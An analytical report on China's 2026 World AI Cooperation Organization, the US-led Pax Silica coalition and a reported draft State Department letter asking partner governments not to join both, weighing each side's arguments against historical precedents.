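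Many of the signatories already cooperate with China in other groups. Nine of the ten members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic forum that China and Russia dominate, had signed by the end of July. India, the exception, had joined Pax Silica in February. Several signatories, including Russia, Belarus, Iran, Cuba and Venezuela, have been under heavy American sanctions and had little prospect of an invitation from Washington.

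But this doesn't describe every signatory. Brazil and Indonesia are large democracies that trade with both sides, Serbia and Georgia are candidates for EU membership, and Vietnam disputes parts of the South China Sea with China. These governments had other options, so their signatures are better evidence that the offer had some appeal.

The rank of the signatories varied. Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan sent deputy prime ministers to the July ceremony, Indonesia sent its coordinating minister for economic affairs, and Russia sent Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy chief of staff in the presidential office. Of the countries that signed on 31 July, Brunei and Togo sent ministers, Iran and Sudan had their ambassadors sign, and Vietnam sent only its embassy's chargé d'affaires, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026), published by China's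 Ministry of Foreign Affairs. A lower-ranking official's signature has the same legal force as a minister's, but the choice of signatory may reflect how much attention a government wanted to draw to the signing.

No Western country signed. Reuters knew in August of only one country in both groupings, so Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the Philippines, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates were also absent. WAICO therefore lacked almost every country outside China that makes advanced chips or the machines for producing them. The prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand spoke at the opening of the conference and congratulated the founders, but this did not commit either country to joining.

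Tanner and colleagues report that experts at a meeting on 23 July thought WAICO had "few African participants". That is hard to reconcile with Reuters' count, which included ten African countries among the first 29 signatories. Three more signed the following week.

### What members can expect

According to Xinhua's report, WAICO's first priority is capacity building, which means helping countries train people and set up the institutions they need to use AI themselves. WAICO is to do this through policy exchanges, technical cooperation, training and joint research. There is demand for this help among governments. The organisers of the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva ten days before the signing, collected more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, according to Tanner and colleagues, while most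 other groups put safety first. A UN scientific panel had estimated that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, which leaves about 10% for all other countries.

Xi promised in his speech that China would offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes and seminars over five years. He said it would also let 30 countries use MAZU, an AI-run weather-warning system, and set up centres for applying AI with six regional or political groups, including the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN).

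The training offer is modest, at 1,000 places a year. Split evenly, that is between seven and eight places for each of the more than 130 developing countries in the UN's Group of 77, or about 28 for each country if only those that had signed by the end of July took part. A seminar may last only a week or two, and Xi did not say how many places would be for longer courses.

As Lin described them, these promises do not depend on joining WAICO. China made them to developing countries in general, and the regional centres would serve groups that include several Pax Silica members. Singapore and the Philippines are in ASEAN, for example, and Qatar and the UAE are in the Arab League. This makes the offer look less like a reward for loyalty. It also gives governments less reason to join the treaty, since they can get the training without it.

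Countries can also use open-weight models without joining WAICO. Experts at the July meeting suggested that China had so far done more for capacity building by releasing such models than through diplomatic commitments. WAICO could make the models more useful by training engineers or adapting software to local languages, and Xinhua's report mentions jointly built open-source "ecosystems". But WAICO can't easily guarantee the supply of models, because companies decide what to release. The same experts had noticed Chinese developers moving towards staged releases under commercial pressure.

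WAICO's second priority is to match supply and demand, so that a country that needs a crop-disease detector, for example, can find someone to build it. Under this priority, Xinhua also mentions "AI Plus" (人工智能+), the Chinese government's programme for using AI across China's economy. Members are to pursue it according to their national conditions.

Downloading a model does not give a government a part in writing the rules. At APEC Xi had spoken of cooperation on "governance rules and technological standards", and Lin used nearly the same words after the signing. Technical standards specify details such as data formats, testing methods and how one system passes instructions to another. They have commercial consequences, since a company whose products already meet the standard has a head start over one that must redesign its products. Most developing countries have few specialists to send to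 the committees that write these standards. A commentary in China's state-owned *Economic Daily* called their representation in AI governance seriously inadequate and the existing system fragmented. The complaint about representation is fair, though a new organisation without the United States, Japan or the EU could also add to the fragmentation.

### The UN Secretary-General in Shanghai

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, attended the signing and spoke at the opening of the conference the next day. His presence gave the organisation more standing than its membership alone would have, and Chinese officials and media mentioned his attendance in nearly every account. Xinhua reported that he called WAICO a "natural development" of the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles Xi put forward in 2023. Lin told reporters that Guterres and the three national leaders who spoke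 had praised China's contribution and "echoed" Xi's proposals.

However, Guterres signed nothing, the ministry's account lists him among the guests, and the UN did not become a member or sponsor. A Secretary-General can encourage an initiative but cannot commit the UN's 193 member states to it, and the General Assembly had given WAICO no mandate. He had also opened the Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 July, where he called for a worldwide system of AI governance. In Shanghai he said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" and that every nation needs a seat at the table. Chinese officials could take this as support against American dominance, but it applies equally to WAICO, which four-fifths of the world's countries had not joined.

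WAICO's formal relationship with the UN was still undecided. When The Paper asked Lin about it on 17 July, he said China is committed to AI governance "under the UN framework" and supports the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. He did not say how WAICO and the UN would divide the work. According to Xinhua, WAICO's third priority is to defend the UN Charter and support the UN's role, and its members will "explore" cooperation with the UN later.

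### Governance, development or influence

Tanner and colleagues summarised the views of experts who met a week after the signing, under a rule that kept their remarks anonymous. Some of them called WAICO "more of an optics exercise than offering any clear commitments". That was a reasonable first impression, since nobody had publicly announced a budget or any obligations for members. But it may undervalue the treaty, because an organisation with organs and decision-making procedures can take on work that its founders never planned. Pax Silica has neither, and several participants also wondered what it had to offer without a public framework or roadmap.

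WAICO could be seen as a governance body because it would be permanent and its members might adopt common technical standards. The UN's Global Dialogue includes every country, but as of July its mandate covered only one more session, in New York in May 2027. WAICO would have a year-round secretariat. If nearly 40 countries adopted common technical standards, companies that wanted to sell there would have to take those standards into account, regardless of Washington's view of the organisation. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told the conference that WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping global AI. The RCC called it an important step towards balanced "rules of the game".

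These opinions come from a founding member and from a body that includes six founding members. The summaries mention no power to inspect a laboratory, investigate an accident or bind a government that disagrees. Safety is among the general aims, and the RCC's list of objectives includes "safe, ethical, and trustworthy" AI, but none of the three priorities in Xinhua's report concerns testing dangerous models or reporting incidents. WAICO also has no American member, so it could not supervise most of the companies that build the most capable models. It could in principle agree rules for Chinese developers, though nothing suggests China intends to let other governments regulate its companies.

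The documents better support the development reading. Capacity building comes first among the priorities, most signatories are developing countries, and a ministry in Togo or Laos could use the training places and the weather-warning system. Participants at the July meeting observed that China was presenting itself as a partner that helps countries build their own capability, in contrast to an exclusive club. This reading is weakest on funding, because the most specific promises are China's own and WAICO may only coordinate programmes that Chinese ministries would have run anyway.

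Those who see WAICO as an instrument of Chinese influence can point out that China proposed it, hosts it and organised the signing. Xi described it as "a major move by China", and Lin presented it as part of two of Xi's foreign policy programmes, the "community with a shared future for humanity" and the Global Governance Initiative. A platform that matches supply and demand will probably get much of its supply from China, because few other members have sizeable AI companies. Engineers who train on Chinese systems are likely to keep using them. Tanner and colleagues write in their briefing that China has ambitions to build "an alternative institutional structure for AI governance".

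Much of this is compatible with the development reading. Governments that pay for training abroad usually hope for goodwill and customers in return, and the United States hopes for the same from its AI exports. Influence becomes a more serious objection if members cannot refuse what China proposes, which depends on the voting rules and on who funds WAICO. At the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China also initiated and hosts, China holds a little over a quarter of the votes and the most important decisions need three-quarters, so China can block them alone. Brazil, Indonesia and Vietnam would have good reason to resist a similar arrangement in WAICO, unless the agreement they signed already contains one.

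## The draft American letter

Michael Martina of Reuters reported on the draft letter on 14 August 2026, four weeks after the WAICO signing. He relied on an internal State Department document and one American official, who asked for anonymity because colleagues were still discussing the matter. Reuters could not determine when the document was written or when the department planned to send it, and the department would not comment. Reuters updated the story after AsiaOne copied it, mainly to add a reply from the Chinese embassy in Washington.

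The report quotes three sentences from the letter and the phrase "choose deliberately". None of these contains the threat that made the news, which is that countries will lose their place in the US-led coalition if they also join China's. In AsiaOne's copy, Reuters opens with this warning but paraphrases it and attributes it to both the official and the draft. It is therefore unclear whether the draft states the penalty explicitly, or how firmly.

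Reuters also wrote that the United States hopes to "starve China of resources" by making countries choose, without attributing this to the draft or to the official. Lazarus (2026), in *The U.S. government wants allies to pick a side*, a *Fortune* newsletter, put the claim more strongly, calling the move "explicitly designed" to starve China of chips, models and minerals. The quoted sentences contain no explicit statement of that aim and no request that any government stop selling anything to China.

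### The quoted sentences

"To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the drafters wrote. They presumably meant that a coalition cannot count on members who also join its competitor. Taken as a general rule, the statement is hard to defend, since the United States belongs to the G20 and APEC alongside China.

The second sentence calls signing the Declaration "a commitment", although the Declaration is not binding. The Next Web said the drafters were trying to close this gap.

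The rule itself is in the remaining sentence, which says that signature "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. It therefore applies only to an initiative that both duplicates Pax Silica's work and has conflicting expectations of its members. WAICO arguably meets neither condition. Its known priorities overlap little with Pax Silica's work on supply chains, and according to Xinhua it leaves members free to cooperate with others. A government that wanted to stay in both could use the letter's wording to argue that the rule did not apply to it.

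The draft letter also refers to "membership". In August no country had ratified the WAICO agreement, so strictly speaking it had no members. The anonymous official objected more broadly to countries "signing up" for the Chinese initiative.

The drafters did not name China in the letter, although the official did. They may have wanted a general rule, or a text that governments could accept without publicly insulting China. But the omission makes the letter vague, because recipients would have to guess which other organisations count as duplicative, and American officials could later change their minds about which ones do.

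### Thirty-five addressees and one Declaration

The draft letter addressed all 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement but relied on a commitment in the Pax Silica Declaration. At least eight of the 35 had never signed the Declaration, so they could not have breached that commitment. The Statement, as published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, does not mention Pax Silica.

Bahrain is one such government, and Estonia is probably another. Estonia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote in *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026) that on 25 June the country became an observer in Pax Silica and signed the "Pax Silica Declaration on Artificial Intelligence", but no text has exactly that title. Since Estonia is missing from the usual lists of Declaration signatories, its minister most likely signed the AI Opportunity Statement.

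If a foreign ministry could mix up the two texts the day after signing one of them, State Department officials could have too. Or the mismatch may have been deliberate. The governments that had signed only the Statement were the most likely to join Pax Silica next, so the department had a reason to tell them the conditions in advance. The letter may also contain a passage addressed to those governments that Reuters did not quote.

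The drafters could instead have appealed to the "common commitment to the principles of trusted partnership" that all 35 governments affirm in the Statement. That phrase would have covered every addressee, but it would have been an even vaguer ground for excluding anyone.

### What exclusion would cost

The price of exclusion depends on what a government already has from Pax Silica.

| Position in August 2026 | Example | What it could lose | What it would probably keep |
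|---|---|---|---|
| Signed the Declaration and the WAICO agreement | Kazakhstan | Summits, joint projects, the planned economic security zone | Its other agreements with Washington |
| Signed the Declaration, outside WAICO | Singapore | The same kinds of benefit, but only if it joined WAICO | Its separate trade and defence ties |
| Observer | Estonia | Its observer status and the prospect of joining | Its other ties with the United States |
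| Signed only the Statement | Bahrain | The prospect of joining | Its other ties with the United States |

For most of these countries the immediate loss would be small, since the coalition had produced few results. Panama, where Pax Pass is to start, had more at stake than a country with no project of its own. A government that valued membership would have done so mainly for what the coalition might become.

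Governments would also have lost little by giving up WAICO, because China's offers of help did not depend on joining. They probably worried more about displeasing whichever power they turned down. In September, 商傳媒's *新加坡擬入中國主導AI組織 專家憂恐引美國科技制裁報復* (2026), a Taiwanese report, relayed analysts' warnings that Singapore could face American technology sanctions if it joined WAICO. Those warnings go well beyond anything Reuters quoted from the draft.

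American chips are the most valuable thing the United States could withhold, but access to them does not depend on membership. The Commerce Department controls chip exports through licences, and the State, Defense and Energy departments help review applications. Under the Commerce Department's October 2023 rules, which predate Pax Silica, exporters needed a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to countries such as Kazakhstan, Qatar, the UAE and Bahrain, but not to Japan or Germany.

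Recent decisions also show that a country could get chips without being a member. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised large chip sales to G42 in the UAE and to Humain, a Saudi state-backed company. The UAE signed the Declaration two months later, and Saudi Arabia had not signed it by August 2026. Washington had even agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. The June order against Anthropic's newest models showed that members could still lose access to American AI.

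Membership might still help in practice, because State Department officials may support licence applications from countries they regard as trusted partners. The European Commission saw enough of a connection that it planned to ask for an assurance about chips. When Axios asked Omran Sharaf, the UAE's assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, about export controls at the June summit, he said it was "too early to tell". But the quoted passages do not mention licences, so a government that read them as a threat to its chip supply would be inferring that threat.

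### The case for exclusive membership

American officials have not published a full argument for the rule. It can be pieced together from the draft, the anonymous official's remarks and Helberg's public statements:

1. A country can keep AI technology secure only if it works with partners it can trust.
2. A government that joins a rival project is a less trustworthy partner.
3. Pax Silica should therefore admit only governments that stay out of the rival project.

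The need for trusted partners is the easiest part to accept. China has near-monopolies over some critical minerals, and Reuters noted that it had used them to retaliate in the tariff war that President Trump began in 2025. The United States therefore has good reason to look for suppliers who will not cut it off. It also has reason to care who handles its chips, since a buyer in a third country can pass them on. The idea was part of the project from the start, as the signatories of the Declaration support "a shared and trusted ecosystem of AI developers and vendors" in the text published by the Government of Lithuania.

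Verification can also provide security, without relying on trust alone. G42's proposed chip-tracking system would replace periodic audits, and Middle East AI News reported that the company offered it as a model for other Pax Silica countries. With such a system, the United States could check what a partner does with chips, regardless of which organisations the partner belongs to. But verification works much less well for what engineers know than for hardware in a known data centre.

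The H200 decision is also hard to reconcile with treating a partner's seat in a Chinese-led forum as a danger. Officials could fairly reply that the H200 was no longer Nvidia's best chip and that they were protecting the newer ones, but that means controlling particular products, which export licences already do.

The claim that joint membership makes a partner less trustworthy is more doubtful. The official told Reuters it was difficult to see how a country could "credibly" present itself as a trusted partner in one technology ecosystem while joining an initiative "designed by China to advance a competing vision for AI". This argument has some merit. Engineers from a member country might share what they know in joint research, and a government that depends on both powers is open to pressure from both. The two projects also conflict on one principle, since WAICO's stated aims include global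 governance of AI, which the Trump administration rejects. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, rejected it at a summit in India in February 2026, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

But the United States has accepted partners with comparable ties. India and the UAE belong to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China and Russia, and the BRICS leaders issued a joint statement on AI governance in July 2025. The United States admitted both countries to Pax Silica about half a year later. Bean writes that the second phase of Pax Pass, a State Department project, is even to cover Indonesia, a WAICO signatory that had not joined Pax Silica.

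WAICO membership would also be a poor test of who leaks technology. A company can smuggle chips from a country that has signed no agreement in Shanghai, and a ministry that sends officials to a Chinese training course may have no chips at all. *WAICO confronts Pax Silica* (Shkurti Özdemir, 2026), published in the Turkish newspaper *Daily Sabah* two weeks before the Reuters report, argues that governments manage their dependencies across the AI stack, from minerals to legal norms, rather than simply choosing sides. If this is right, American officials would learn more by asking who runs a country's data centres than by asking which agreements its foreign minister has signed.

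Even if a second membership made a partner somewhat less trustworthy, that alone would not justify requiring exclusive membership. The State Department could keep such a partner out of sensitive projects and still buy its minerals. Expelling it might backfire, because the coalition exists largely to secure supplies and an excluded supplier would have more reason to sell to China.

There are better reasons for an exclusive rule than those in the quoted passages. If members can belong to both groupings without penalty, each has an incentive to take what it can from both, and few may be willing to accept the burdens of joint export controls, which Reuters listed among Pax Silica's aims. Warning governments early is also kinder, because in August those that had signed the WAICO agreement could still decline to ratify it, and those that had not signed could stay out with little fuss.

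The rule may have been meant less for Kazakhstan than for countries that might follow it. A week before the Reuters report, IANS's *Pax Silica and WAICO may herald new era of bloc politics* (2026) cited reports that others might also join both groupings. American officials had some reason to worry. In September, CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026) reported that Singapore, a founding signatory of the Pax Silica Declaration, was considering an invitation to WAICO.

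Helberg had meanwhile told Politico that by aligning their economic policies, the partners could "basically block" the Belt and Road Initiative and deny China the chance to buy ports and transport corridors, in an interview quoted in Gizmodo's *Trump Administration Wants to Achieve Pax Silica Through AI*. Exclusive membership makes more sense if the aim is to limit China's reach than if it is to secure supply chains, because a member that joins a Chinese organisation would undermine that aim even if no chip or secret leaked. But this is a different argument from the one about trust, and it asks more of partners, many of whom joined for investment and chips and still trade heavily with China.

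The draft is also hard to reconcile with the White House's promotion of "sovereign AI technologies" to partners in February. American officials seem to mean that a country should own and run its AI systems, preferably American ones. Some partners mean more by sovereignty. Sharaf told Axios that the UAE wanted "strategic autonomy through international collaboration with trusted partners". In Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), published a week later, he asked for partners to have a part in designing technology controls, "rather than having something that gets imposed". An EU representative told the same outlet that the EU's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". Neither was talking about WAICO, but both would have grounds to object to a membership rule that Washington drafted alone.

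### The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in 2015

The United States had tried before to keep its partners out of an institution China was founding. Xi proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) in 2013 to finance roads, power stations and similar projects in Asia. The Obama administration questioned whether the bank would have proper lending standards, and American officials privately urged allies, including Australia and South Korea, to stay out.

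The effort failed within weeks after Britain, a close ally, announced on 12 March 2015 that it would join the bank. An American official complained to the *Financial Times* about Britain's "constant accommodation" of China. Germany, France and Italy followed Britain five days later, and Australia and South Korea before the end of the month. The bank had 57 founding members. Of the seven countries that later founded Pax Silica, only the United States and Japan stayed out.

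This looks like a bad sign for the draft letter. Governments did not believe that joining the bank would do much damage to their relations with Washington, and they were mostly right. They also argued that members can improve an institution's rules from inside, an argument that applies equally well to WAICO. European pressure probably did help bring the bank's standards closer to those of older lenders.

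The comparison fails in some important respects. The AIIB had $100 billion in authorised capital and contracts to award, so staying out had an obvious disadvantage, whereas nobody had announced a budget for WAICO. Unlike the Obama administration, the State Department in 2026 had a coalition from which it could exclude countries that joined, although the coalition's benefits were mostly still to come. No major American ally had signed the WAICO agreement by August, so the others had no example to follow as they had followed Britain into the AIIB.

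### The Clean Network in 2020

The closer precedent is the US campaign against Huawei during Trump's first term. The Next Web's *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* called the letter the "Huawei-era 5G pressure campaign, restaged for large language models". American officials feared that Huawei, the Chinese company that was the largest maker of mobile network equipment, could give the Chinese government a way to spy on or disrupt other countries' networks. In 2020 the State Department gathered its efforts under the name Clean Network and asked governments and telephone companies to keep Chinese suppliers out of their networks, cloud services, app stores and undersea cables.

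The department counted some 60 countries as participants by the time Trump left office in January 2021, but their actions varied widely. Brazil declared its support for the Clean Network's principles in November 2020, but a year later it auctioned its 5G frequencies without barring operators from using Huawei. In March 2019 the American ambassador to Germany warned the country's economy minister in a letter that the United States might share less intelligence if Huawei helped build Germany's 5G network. The German government did not agree on a timetable for removing Huawei's equipment from critical parts of the network until 2024.

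Britain changed course faster, in response to a US export control rather than an invitation to join a coalition. In January 2020 it decided to let Huawei supply a limited part of its 5G network, despite months of American pressure. In May the US Commerce Department restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. British security officials concluded that they could no longer rely on Huawei's supply chain, and in July the government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of the year and ordered companies to remove existing equipment by 2027.

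If the same holds for AI, a letter about membership will have less effect than a decision about chips. But the Clean Network differed from the draft letter in what it asked for. Its organisers objected to a specific company's equipment, which a telephone company could replace with products from Ericsson or Nokia. Removing it was expensive but directly reduced the risk that worried them. The draft letter asked only that governments stay out of certain organisations, which would be much cheaper but achieve much less, since a country that left WAICO could go on using Chinese models. The Next Web therefore exaggerates when it compares the letter to a demand that allies "rip one vendor out of the stack".

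### Reactions from 14 to 18 August

China's embassy responded first, telling Reuters that it objected to politicising trade and technology, a point Lin Jian made more sharply a few days later. The *Global Times*, a newspaper in the same state-run group as the *People's Daily*, followed on 16 August with a longer attack, *US AI take-sides push risks tech split, seen as futile gamble* (Qi and Yin, 2026). In it, Li Yong of the China Society for WTO Studies said Washington was "drawing a digital curtain to split the global market in two". He expected two sets of technical standards, with costs for the whole world, and attributed the plan to American anxiety about the success of Chinese open-source models.

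In the same article, Hu Qimu, of a Chinese forum on the digital economy, argued that American companies spend heavily on algorithms but have to earn the money back in the real economy, and that China's factories offer a vast number of uses for those algorithms. Qi and Yin cited Apple, which was reportedly testing Chinese memory chips because AI data centres had caused a shortage, although the US commerce secretary did not want it to buy them.

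The example shows that cutting China out of supply chains can hurt American companies. It is less relevant to the draft letter, since a rule about membership would not stop Apple or anyone else from buying Chinese chips. Qi and Yin quote no one from the 35 governments or anyone who defends the plan. Their prediction that the plan is "doomed to fail" is based on Li's claim that countries prefer a multipolar world.

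Reactions elsewhere were less hostile to Pax Silica itself. The Next Web wrote that the letter would put Europe in exactly the position it had hoped to avoid, and cited an argument by Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, that the United States should not block Chinese models because bans tend to backfire. Zuckerberg has a commercial interest in the subject because Meta has published its own open-weight models.

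Ian Bremmer, who founded the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, took a more balanced view on 17 August. In GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world’s AI alliances?* (2026), he called Pax Silica "good" and "overdue" but doubted that the United States should tie it to a choice between the two powers. He observed that many governments already feared becoming too dependent on the United States, and asked whether they would want to bet on Trump policies that "might not have staying power". The Clean Network partly supports his doubt, because the Biden administration dropped the name. But that administration kept up the pressure on Huawei and tightened the controls on chips, so a government that expected in 2020 that the next president would soften American policy towards China would have been wrong.

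## China's case against blocs, and how well it holds

Lin Jian's answer to the draft letter combines opposition to bloc confrontation with support for digital sovereignty. Chinese diplomats had warned against bloc confrontation for years before they applied the phrase to AI. They adopted digital sovereignty as a principle only in July 2026, though it grew out of an older doctrine about the internet.

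### Bloc confrontation

Chinese officials use "bloc" to mean a group of states that organises against an outsider, with Cold War military alliances as the standard example. China was a Soviet ally in the 1950s, but the two countries fell out, and in 1982 Chinese leaders announced that China would never attach itself to any great power. Its diplomats have since blamed alliances elsewhere on a "Cold War mentality". China still has one defence treaty, with North Korea.

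Xi Jinping proposed the Global Security Initiative, a set of principles, on 21 April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In it, he asked countries to reject "group politics and bloc confrontation" and to take one another's legitimate security concerns seriously. China and Russia had opposed further NATO enlargement in a joint statement that February.

This is hard to reconcile with the other half of Lin's answer. A country that applies to join NATO is choosing its partners, as Finland and Sweden did in May 2022. If every state may choose its partners, a group that states join freely can't be wrong simply because it is a bloc. Chinese officials would presumably reply that they object only to groups directed against someone else. Xinhua's *China urges NATO to do serious soul-searching* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Lin called NATO a "Cold War relic" and urged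 it to stop instigating confrontation. But the members of an alliance and the country they fear rarely agree on whether it is defensive, and Xi's initiative offers no way to settle such disagreements.

Chinese diplomats had extended the phrase to technology by May 2023, when the foreign ministry published *China's Positions on Global Digital Governance*, its submission to the UN talks on the Global Digital Compact. The ministry cited the UN Secretary-General's warning about two markets, two sets of standards and two supply chains, and argued that camps would only hold back development. The Chinese text contains 阵营对抗, the same four characters Lin used three years later. In October 2023, Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative added an objection to exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development.

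### From cyber sovereignty to digital sovereignty

Under the older doctrine, cyber sovereignty, a state has the same authority over the internet on its territory as over anything else there. In *Widening scope of digital and AI governance*, Fudan University professor 蔡 (2026) traces the doctrine to a 2010 white paper that placed the internet in China under Chinese jurisdiction. By 2017 sovereignty was one of the four principles of China's strategy for international cooperation in cyberspace.

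Chinese diplomats gave a fuller definition in a paper on cyber sovereignty for a UN working group. They listed four rights of states:

- **Independence:** choosing a path of internet development, a model of governance and public policies without outside interference.
- **Equality:** taking part in making international rules on equal terms.
- **Jurisdiction:** making and enforcing laws on networks, users and data at home, and on some online conduct abroad that has a real and sufficient link to the country.
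- **Defence:** building up cybersecurity and protecting the country's legitimate interests within the framework of the UN Charter.

All four rights belong to governments. The Chinese government has relied heavily on the right of jurisdiction to justify censoring content and blocking foreign websites.

In July 2026 China gave the UN's Global Mechanism on information and communications technologies a new position paper, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026). The General Assembly set up the mechanism in November 2025 as the first permanent UN forum on how states use such technologies, according to the Henan government's *China's cyber governance stance hailed* (2026). The position paper affirms each country's right to choose its own path in AI and its own "AI technologies, products, and services", then says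 "No country should be forced to take sides."

The paper also rejected "exclusionary arrangements" and "small-circle governance", and called for global supply chains to stay open. Lin presented it on 22 July as "another important principle after cyber sovereignty" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 22, 2026*, 2026). Four weeks later, he answered the draft letter with essentially the same argument, applied to partners instead of technologies.

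The older principle of cyber sovereignty requires outsiders to leave a government's networks alone, but the new right to choose AI products also requires someone to keep supplying them. 蔡 observes that sovereignty in this sense requires material capacity, which many developing countries lack: 5G networks cover 84% of people in high-income countries and 4% in low-income ones. Some Chinese scholars also see a danger in the concept. The article *数字主权与全球数字治理* (Digital Sovereignty and Global Digital Governance) warns that governments could stretch it into excessive regulation and hasten Western "digital decoupling" from China.

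### European and Indian versions

European politicians mostly use "digital sovereignty" to mean reducing their dependence on foreign suppliers, chiefly American ones, and making foreign companies obey EU law. Individuals can also enforce that law. In 2020 the EU's highest court struck down an arrangement for sending personal data to the United States after a complaint by the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems. None of the four rights on the Chinese list would allow a citizen to bring such a challenge.

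Both versions do reflect a worry about American suppliers. Tao and Sun (2026) noted in the *Global Times* article *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* that European lawmakers renewed their calls for digital independence after Washington blocked foreign access to Anthropic's newest models in June. Many of those lawmakers would also want protection from Chinese suppliers.

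The Indian government has pursued the idea mainly by backing its own public systems, such as the payments network UPI, and by keeping data in the country. The central bank has required companies to store payment data in India since 2018. In June 2020, after a deadly clash on the Chinese border, India banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps, citing national sovereignty and security. China's embassy called the ban discriminatory and suggested it broke World Trade Organization rules.

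That complaint is hard to reconcile with a right to choose technologies, which ought to include a right to refuse them. China could make the same complaint again under the position paper, which also calls for a "non-discriminatory development environment" and warns against "over-securitization". In practice, China has treated governments as freer to choose Chinese technology than to refuse it.

### Statements from April to August 2026

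Lin's answer was in line with what Chinese officials had said for months. Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026) reports that on 24 April another foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, rejected American accusations about the intellectual property of AI laboratories.

Mao Ning's remarks of 5 June were gentler. The state broadcaster CCTV asked her about "bloc confrontation" in technology, but she did not repeat the phrase. She said that AI should not belong to major countries, still less be "dominated by contest and rivalry" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on June 5, 2026*, 2026). Some English reports, such as Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026), use the word "confrontation" because they translate her remarks differently. She also presented the planned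 WAICO as a way to build consensus through dialogue.

On 16 July, the day of the WAICO signing, CCTV asked Lin about an argument in *The Economist* that China's open-source AI was a trap. He replied that China opposes "drawing lines along ideological difference and conducting technological blockade" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026*, 2026). This did not address the magazine's point about the risks of depending on China. He came closer later that day, in an answer about Western talk of a Chinese "tribute system" in Asia, when he said that countries should seek "mutual success, not one-way dependence".

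The commerce ministry took a harsher tone on 27 July in a dispute over distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had built Kimi K3, a model released on 16 July, by distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a large scale, and had probably trained it on Nvidia chips in Thailand. DW (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had raised the possibility of sanctions, while Moonshot attributed the model's performance to its own architectural improvements. American officials were also considering a ban on advanced Chinese models, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026).

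A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called the American threats "a typical form of AI hegemonism" in *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Announcement of Plans to Investigate*. The spokesperson argued that Chinese companies had released their models too soon after the American ones for the distillation charge to be credible, and added that many American companies distil Chinese models. CSET points out in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026) that the ministry both denied the distillation and defended the practice as common. Both claims can be true, but the denial matters less if the practice is common.

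The ministry also promised "all necessary measures" against any action that caused substantive harm to China. *'No choice but to take necessary countermeasures'* (Wu and Leung, 2026) reports that China imposed sanctions in early August in response to American trade restrictions. Lin made no such threat on 19 August. Sanctions on Moonshot would have hurt a Chinese company directly, whereas the draft letter was addressed to other governments and had not been sent.

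### The argument in premises

Lin gave his reasons in a few sentences, and they imply roughly this argument:

1. Every state may choose its own partners in AI.
2. The letter would take that choice away from the governments that receive it.
3. Governments that can't have both partners end up in rival camps.
4. Rival camps are bad for the development and governance of AI, so the United States should not send the letter.

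Few governments would dispute the first premise, and the American drafters also presented the matter as a choice.

The second premise is much weaker. A partnership needs the consent of both sides, so a country's right to choose its partners does not oblige them to accept. Lin's "all countries" includes the United States, so if Singapore may decide whom to work with, the United States may too. Under the letter, a government could still choose Washington, Beijing or neither. It would lose only the option of combining them, which always depended partly on their consent.

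China's best reply is that conditions mean something different when they come from a supplier that others can hardly do without. Competition law in many countries makes this distinction. A small company may require its customers to buy only from it, but a dominant company that does so can face penalties because its customers have no real alternative. The United States has most of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, as Tanner and colleagues noted. American companies also design most of the chips that others want to buy, so a minister in a small country might reasonably take an American condition as an order.

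No competition law applies between states, though, and international law sets a high bar for coercion. In its 1986 ruling on American pressure against Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that a state may not coerce another over matters the other is entitled to decide freely, including its foreign policy. But the court did not find that the American economic measures, including a trade embargo and an end to aid, broke this rule. Exclusion from a voluntary coalition is much milder than an embargo.

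Lin's complaint was political and need not meet a legal test, but its force depends on what a government stands to lose. Reuters reported a threat to a government's place in Pax Silica, not to its supply of chips. A government that had received little from the coalition could refuse the condition without losing much. If American officials tied chip licences to the same condition, the charge of coercion would be much stronger. It would still be fairly weak for AI models, because anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model.

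The third premise exaggerates the letter's effect. Reuters knew of only one country in both groupings in August, so the memberships hardly overlapped before anyone had sent a letter. More than a hundred countries had joined neither. It is reasonable to object that an exclusive rule would harden the existing division and discourage other countries from bridging it, but the rule would not create the division.

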